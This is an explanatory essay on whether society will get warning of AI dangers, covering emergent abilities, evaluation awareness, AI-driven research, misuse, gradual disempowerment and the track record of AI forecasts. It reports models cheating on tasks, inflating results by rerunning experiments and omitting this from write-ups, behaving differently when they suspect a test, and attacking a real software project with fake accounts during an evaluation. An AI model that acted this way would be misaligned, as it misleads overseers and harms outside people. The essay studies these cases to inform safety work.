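In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered people who thought it was too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. He asked what event they would treat as the signal to start. He thought no such event would come before AGI itself.

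He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. Some students sat alone, some in threes, and some with two actors told to ignore the smoke. The experimenters waited up to six minutes for someone to report it.

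| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 18 of 24 students |
| Three students | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two passive actors | 1 of 10 students |

Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Students coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept writing. Some said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had looked at the others to judge whether this was an emergency, and had seen people trying to look calm while they did the same.

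Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm ends this stalemate because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching but none that would work like an alarm, because people can always explain an advance away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed. AI researchers also tended to write that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, which would leave almost no time to adapt.

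He suggested that people who think a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years is too uncertain to act on check their motives by imagining that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees that it calls for action. If acting seems easy in that case, uncertainty about the date was not what had been stopping them.

Yudkowsky also did not trust experts to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel that had just agreed AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said that scores on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, would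 not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. That forecast held by only a few months, as the best models reached about 90% in mid-2019.

The result of the smoke experiment does not hold in every situation. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of video from real public conflicts in three places, which found about a 90% chance that at least one bystander intervened, with the highest chance in the biggest crowds. But a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent might be steam. The experiment is a guide to how people respond to ambiguous dangers, and Yudkowsky claims that AI will be one.

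A better reply is that people can agree in advance on what counts as a warning. Children leave a school quickly when the alarm rings because they have practised. A regulator could choose a measurable threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and commit to a response before any model reaches it. It could do this without everyone agreeing that AGI is close. Institutions also act without general agreement when a harm is visible, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

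Better information alone has not brought agreement. In late 2026, Axios spoke to more than 20 sources about fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic that the most advanced models might never be safe to release. The researchers had about the best view of the evidence that anyone has, but they still disagreed. According to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, some thought the technical problems could be solved, while others wanted their employers to permanently stop training ever more intelligent models.

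### Abilities that appear abruptly

A threshold gives little warning if models go from far below it to far above it in one step. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases that looked like this. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

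GPT-3, for instance, could barely add three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters. On a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM, with much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. The experts who knew GPT-3 best had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw. Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge in the same way, including deception that nobody intended.

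Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, which is a simplification, the model's score is

*p*^*L*.

With a ten-step task, steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden leap on the whole.

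| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, its success rate on the whole task rises more than fivefold. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes all ten about once in 165 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks and look incapable.

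Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth curve. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

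Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection and thought it incomplete. They had found that small models improved on a smoother measure while their test scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also think the result does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others. If researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies may acquire an ability and others may not, so the average score rises gradually even though each copy's score jumps.

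Many harms are all-or-nothing too, so a danger can arrive abruptly even if the underlying skill has improved steadily for years. Someone using AI to break into a network, for example, gains little from completing nine steps out of ten. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, therefore went too far in suggesting that the finding might end the worry about unpredictable abilities. The finding is still useful because it shows that anyone who measures the separate steps can get a warning.

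The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts how many steps each model completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Even so, progress has been faster than it estimated. In November 2025 AISI thought that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Two new models, one of them Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Tests like this can also only measure progress toward dangers that someone has already thought of.

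### Problems hidden from outsiders

Evidence of a problem may exist without reaching anyone who could act on it. AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, and some of their strongest models stay unreleased. In November 2026 the public learned that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Alpöge chose to announce the proof, but a company has less reason to announce that an unreleased model is good at something dangerous. Until it does, regulators are planning for the models they know about.

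Even the company that develops a model may not know how it will behave, because models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model that recognises a test can give the answers it expects the testers to want. If it does, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

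Evidence from OpenAI complicates this worry. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respected warnings with how they behaved in similar situations drawn from anonymised records of real use. In 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Yet all six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

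This seems to have happened because the models often guessed the test's purpose wrong. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models are a small sample and that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones. It is somewhat reassuring that the models were not simply behaving well for the test. But the gap of almost 40 points shows that a test score depends heavily on what the model thinks the test is for. A more capable model will presumably guess right more often, and that alone would make it look safer.

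A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Nobody came to harm, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

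Companies can reduce secrecy by giving outsiders access to models before release, and have begun to do so, but the resulting tests do not always give a clear answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in June 2026 and could read its raw reasoning. METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if the cheating attempts were left out. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Without METR's evaluation, though, the public would not have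 learned that the measurement had failed.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do research, the time between one danger and the next may shrink. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. They expect this to bring a rapid series of important, hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

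To give a sense of the speed, here is how long some periods of the nuclear age lasted, and how long each would have lasted if events had moved ten times faster.

| Period | Actual length | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of nuclear fission to Hiroshima | 6 years 8 months | 8 months |
| Hiroshima to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Almost 23 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |

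MacAskill and Moorhouse think the acceleration would be uneven. This matters because if everything sped up equally, warning time and adaptation time would shrink by the same proportion. AI systems can work faster and in greater numbers, but ministers still need to sleep, courts still have to hear both sides, and voters still choose a government every four or five years. People also need time to change their minds about an unfamiliar moral question, and better software may not shorten that time much.

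Suppose a danger gives 60 months of warning and society needs 39 to respond, leaving 21 months to spare. Now suppose technology moves ten times faster, which cuts the warning to 6 months, and AI speeds up the 27 months of analysis, drafting and engineering in the response tenfold. The other 12 months, spent on hearings, negotiations and votes, take as long as before. The response now takes 14.7 months instead of 39, but society still finishes almost nine months late.

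Institutions could let AI make more of their decisions, and some probably will. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this cannot solve every problem, because some will arise before anyone has an AI good enough to trust with them, and some opportunities to act will close early. Technological progress also has slow steps, such as running clinical trials for a new drug or building a factory for a new weapon, so a century of progress in a decade is far from certain even with excellent AI researchers.

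AI also cannot yet do the research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method for training models and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

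GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods from memory. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning included statements that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Newer models did not fully match the human method even though it was probably in their training data, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

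In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI that produces a thousand bad proofs and one good one has succeeded. In Epoch's test, by contrast, the models had to judge noisy experiments themselves, and they did so poorly and dishonestly. A human would have had to check everything they reported, which limits how much AI can speed up the work.

One task and one target method are not enough to settle how close automation is, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Research can also accelerate long before machines do all of it. In an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* (2026), OpenAI said that its internal use of AI agents, measured by the text they process, grew about 22-fold in six months. OpenAI concedes that such figures do not measure research progress. Even so, much of the warning that MacAskill and Moorhouse want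 people to use would have to come from inside AI companies, where researchers will notice an acceleration first.

### Misuse

Criminals who adopt AI skip nearly all the slow work that delays adoption at hospitals and law firms. An AI-written fraud that fails 99 times in 100 can still be profitable, because the failures cost almost nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay answering the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy, and that an attacker can do harm without any organisation having to adopt anything. They base their confidence about misuse instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability and on how well society prepares.

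They point to software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. Defenders also have chances to stop a biological attack. An attacker who gets good instructions from an AI still has to buy materials, find equipment and master techniques that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and governments can track dangerous materials.

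These are good reasons to expect that society can eventually absorb a lot of misuse, but they apply less to the first months. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites for a period in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk now. Defenders still have to go through the slow process that attackers avoid. Being a year late in defending against an engineered disease could be much worse than being a year late with a computer worm, where the loss is usually money. The first successful attack using a disease might also be the largest.

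### Change too slow to trigger a response

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a danger that would not begin with an attack. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture depends on people to make it and pass it on. If AI can fill all of these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI disobeys anyone.

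Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that replaces them, and a government that refuses AI advice falls behind its rivals. The effects also spread between institutions. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying, which weakens the laws that protect those workers, and on media that makes the change seem natural. People become less able to reverse the process as the need to do so grows.

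A hypothetical country gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. As AI takes over more work, that share falls by two percentage points a year, and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, so there is no shock in any year's budget. After 25 years the share is 10%, and a general strike that would once have brought down the government barely affects its finances.

Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded mainly by oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and political scientists have found that such governments tend to be less democratic. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it kept them. Pensioners are another counterexample to any simple version of the argument. They do little paid work, yet most rich democracies treat them generously because they vote.

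Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other citizens, most of whom expect to grow old themselves. There has never been a state that needed almost no one, so their argument rests far more on reasoning about incentives than on data.

A slow-moving harm can still be corrected. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Scientists could measure the ozone, manufacturers could develop substitutes, and the damage did not weaken governments' power to act. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable measure, although Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much economic activity and decision-making passes from people to AI. It would also weaken the people who would have to respond. To keep the option of reversing course, a society would have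 to set limits before it felt any need for them.

### Whether smaller incidents come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a general reason to doubt sudden disasters. He argued that many people are trying to build useful AI and will use each system as soon as it is profitable. So before anyone has an AI that can transform the world, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already changing it a great deal. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. By the same reasoning, an AI capable of causing a catastrophe should come after others that caused serious but survivable accidents.

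Events up to December 2026 fit this fairly well. In the false murder tip, the break-in at Hugging Face and the attack during AISI's evaluation, AI systems took harmful actions that nobody had asked for, but none of these incidents was a catastrophe. AISI tightened its security and monitoring after the attack. There are now several cases of misbehaving AI to study, although some people had expected the first to be catastrophic.

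Someone can accept Christiano's whole argument and still expect institutions to be late, because what he calls "slow" is fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, while the world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year and would take more than 20 years to double. In the United States, it took about 25 years to get from DeHaven's study to a national car safety law.

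A smaller incident also has to lead to the right response in time. In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In November they found chemical traces of sarin near the sect's compound, and they eventually planned to raid it on 22 March 1995. On 20 March, nine months after the Matsumoto attack, the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

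Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of sudden jumps. They argue that what a system can do depends on tools, data and permission as well as intelligence, and that people who use AI become more capable as it improves. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect no large gap to open suddenly between the two. They also think no AI could greatly outperform trained humans at some tasks, such as forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, because these involve too much irreducible uncertainty or resistance.

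Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption doesn't have to wait for institutions. Doctors, lawyers and officials can use a chatbot at work while their employers are still drafting a policy on it. He also argued that the most worrying scenario doesn't require the whole economy to adopt AI, only a few AI companies to use their own systems for research, and that those companies are the keenest adopters.

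*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) further objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is weak evidence of how powerful the technology is. It also uses chess to argue against comparing AI with people who have AI. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted contests in which people and computers played as teams, and for years the teams beat the best computers. By about 2013, the human partner no longer helped. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, people with AI will outperform AI alone only temporarily, and a person who adds nothing to a decision will be poorly placed to catch errors in it.

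These objections weaken the claim that people will stay in control more than they weaken the claim that the economy will change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that offices and factories will take decades to reorganise, and a handful of laboratories could still produce a dangerous system in the meantime. The chess example is also limited, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a hospital or a ministry has to decide what counts as success. People may reasonably insist on keeping that decision even if an AI could make it faster.

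### Unpredicted or ignored

People often say that a disaster came without warning when somebody had predicted it. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. COVID-19 arrived just over three years later. Nobody had predicted that particular virus, but the government knew about the weakness and had not fixed it.

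The two failures call for different remedies. When a harm is unexpected, as with chatbots that fed users' delusions, society has to rely on measures that work against many problems, such as incident reporting and spare capacity in hospitals. When people have predicted a harm and ignored it, another forecast will not help much, because what is missing is somebody with the money, the legal power and a reason to act. Published warnings already exist for misuse, hidden capabilities, faster research and gradual disempowerment, so if any of these causes a disaster, perhaps only the date and the details will be unexpected.

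Kapoor and Narayanan argue that American governments have neglected such preparation, even where people who disagree about AI want the same measures, because the American system lets too many parties block or delay it. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies, states and private bodies to work together. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone.

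Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. He proposed a "law of continued failure", by which an institution incompetent enough to ignore an obvious danger will also mishandle the next warning. He reasoned that an institution able to react well to a shock would mostly have avoided the original mistake. American car safety is a counterexample. Congress neglected car design for decades, while people died in unsafe cars, but it passed a national law within ten months of Nader's book.

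## Which problems were judged near or distant, and when they arrived

A government can prepare for AI problems in the order they will arrive only if it knows that order. Between 2015 and 2018, prominent researchers and companies publicly judged which problems were near and which were distant. Many of the dates they gave have now passed, so we can check how accurate those judgments were.

### Mars, jobs and the next fifteen years

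In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained why he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil. He compared it to working on overpopulation on Mars, which might become a pressing problem one day but nobody could usefully tackle yet. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as putting evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. He worried instead about widespread unemployment, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Fortune (2016) later reported that he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one.

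A Stanford panel of 17 experts put the problems in much the same order. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It was the first report of the university's One Hundred Year Study on AI. The panel thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. GeekWire took the report to mean that there would be no robot uprising for at least 15 years, but that some people would lose their jobs to AI.

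Neither Ng nor the panel has been wrong about the date so far. Nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system, and almost five of the fifteen years remain. Ng's claim that there was nothing productive to do has held up less well. By 2026 a British government institute was testing models for signs of misbehaviour, and AI agents had broken out of test environments into other companies' systems. Unemployment, the supposedly nearer problem, had appeared mainly as weaker hiring of young people in some occupations, and economists still disputed the cause.

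The panel also expected rapid change in the wrong areas. AI100 (2016), a presentation of its work, lists eight areas of study, including transport, service robots, healthcare and entertainment. Partly because the panel had set out to describe life in a typical city, the list omits software development and scientific research, where AI went on to advance fastest.

### Radiologists and drivers

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he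 had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He was partly right about the images. In January 2020 Google researchers described a system that beat six radiologists at reading mammograms. But one study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

Developers of self-driving cars were just as optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. That October Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Both companies missed their dates, and Ford closed its self-driving venture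 in 2022. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, but they took several more years to become common in even a few cities.

Truck drivers were expected to be the first large group of workers hurt by automation. In September 2016, the *Los Angeles Times* warned that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers within a decade. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States grew from about 1.9 million in 2016 to 2.2 million in 2024. In April 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

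### What researchers expected, task by task

People tend to remember predictions that failed, so a survey is a fairer test than a few famous quotations. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks and a few whole jobs. The survey ran in May and June 2016, and 352 researchers replied, 21% of those invited. Each task received estimates from at least 24 of them.

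| Task or job | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | In July 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | In October 2024 a robot from Physical Intelligence could fold laundry, but slowly |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
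| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam for advanced pupils in March 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless on a few routes since 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best human scored 90 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 2059 | AI solved famous open problems in 2026, but people had posed them |
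| Do an AI researcher's job | 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents had studied | Partly automated |

The poker forecast was close, and the laundry forecast was too early. The respondents' forecasts were about three years too late for writing and code, and decades too late for mathematics. AI has clearly reached only the first half of the theorem milestone, which is proving theorems. Live Science reported that in September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Nobody has shown that AI can reliably do the second half, which is choosing which theorems are worth proving.

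The last row concerns the respondents' own work. They expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 31 to 46 years and AI researchers in 80 to 124. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

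More recent forecasts about mathematics were also too cautious. In early 2022, Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. A panel of experts later estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. AI did one or the other less than a year after the panel's estimate.

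Persuasion is another ability that arrived sooner than some experts expected. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not exactly acting against one's own interests, so the prediction has not strictly failed, but it now looks much less likely to hold.

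### Why the errors run in both directions

Forecasters often don't distinguish between when AI will be able to do something and when people will use it. Hinton inferred that hospitals would not need radiologists because AI would read scans, although most of a radiologist's job was other work.

In the 2016 survey, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave it even odds within 45 years. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and answered 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the second question requiring economic deployment, but that question was only about whether such machines "could be built". Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents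 picture real hospitals and courts, which have reasons to keep employing people.

A forecast is better if it estimates separately when AI will be able to do a job and when it will actually do it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge work less than three years after it reaches that point, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. For comparison, he says personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

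Forecasters also misjudge which tasks are hard for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to get a computer to match adults on intelligence tests than to get it to see and move as well as a one-year-old. A truck driver has to handle physical conditions that change every day, and a mistake may kill someone, even though the work looks simpler than a mathematician's.

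Proof of safety is slow as well. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at a constant rate *f* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*fn*). For 95% confidence that chance has to fall to 5%, which gives

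*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A trial with a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years, while a mathematical proof doesn't require one.

Harms that depend on employers or hospitals reorganising tend to come later than the headlines suggest, while harms that one person with a laptop can cause come almost as soon as the technology allows. Forecasters who looked for the second kind did fairly well. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, looked about five years ahead and warned of automated phishing, imitated voices and faster hacking. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated fake.

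Short-range forecasts of AI ability are now quite good. Before 2025 began, hundreds of people predicted how AI would do that year on several tests of research skill, and Epoch AI found the median forecast mostly accurate. The same forecasters were less good at predicting how society would respond. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

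### Current forecasts of highly capable AI

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario "AI 2027" described AI taking over research in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues agreed that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

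Their main evidence is an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR combined many test results into one score and tracked it over time. Until October 2025 the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year, and afterwards by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That implies a pace of

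1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old rate from AI alone. In August the most aggressive of the project's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The group then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
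| Extending the growth in AI's benefit to software research per point of measured ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simplified model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods rely on the same data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate also depends on how hard the tests are assumed to be. Under other assumptions, the score rose between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, which would put AI's contribution anywhere from 8% to 150% of the old pace. METR removed from its public report the evidence that growth in computing does not explain the acceleration. The tests mostly have clear goals and checkable answers, whereas Epoch AI found that models judged noisy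 experiments badly. The forecast is good evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence for a particular month in 2027.

The project has also moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

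One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a longer record. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast for AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped to write "AI 2027", judges that Kokotajlo got most of it right. Among the errors Alexander lists, American chip controls and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and a wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not come.

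Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This is a second forecast, but it is hardly independent of the first if both groups were reacting to the same news.

Larger panels expect a longer wait. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in the industry and "superforecasters", who have good records of forecasting other subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To qualify, an AI system would have to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all their non-physical tasks, at no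 more than five times the cost.

The panel's short-range forecast already looked too low before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the forecast with more than seven months left. This does not refute a date of 2050, but the panel may also be underestimating progress over the next eight years.

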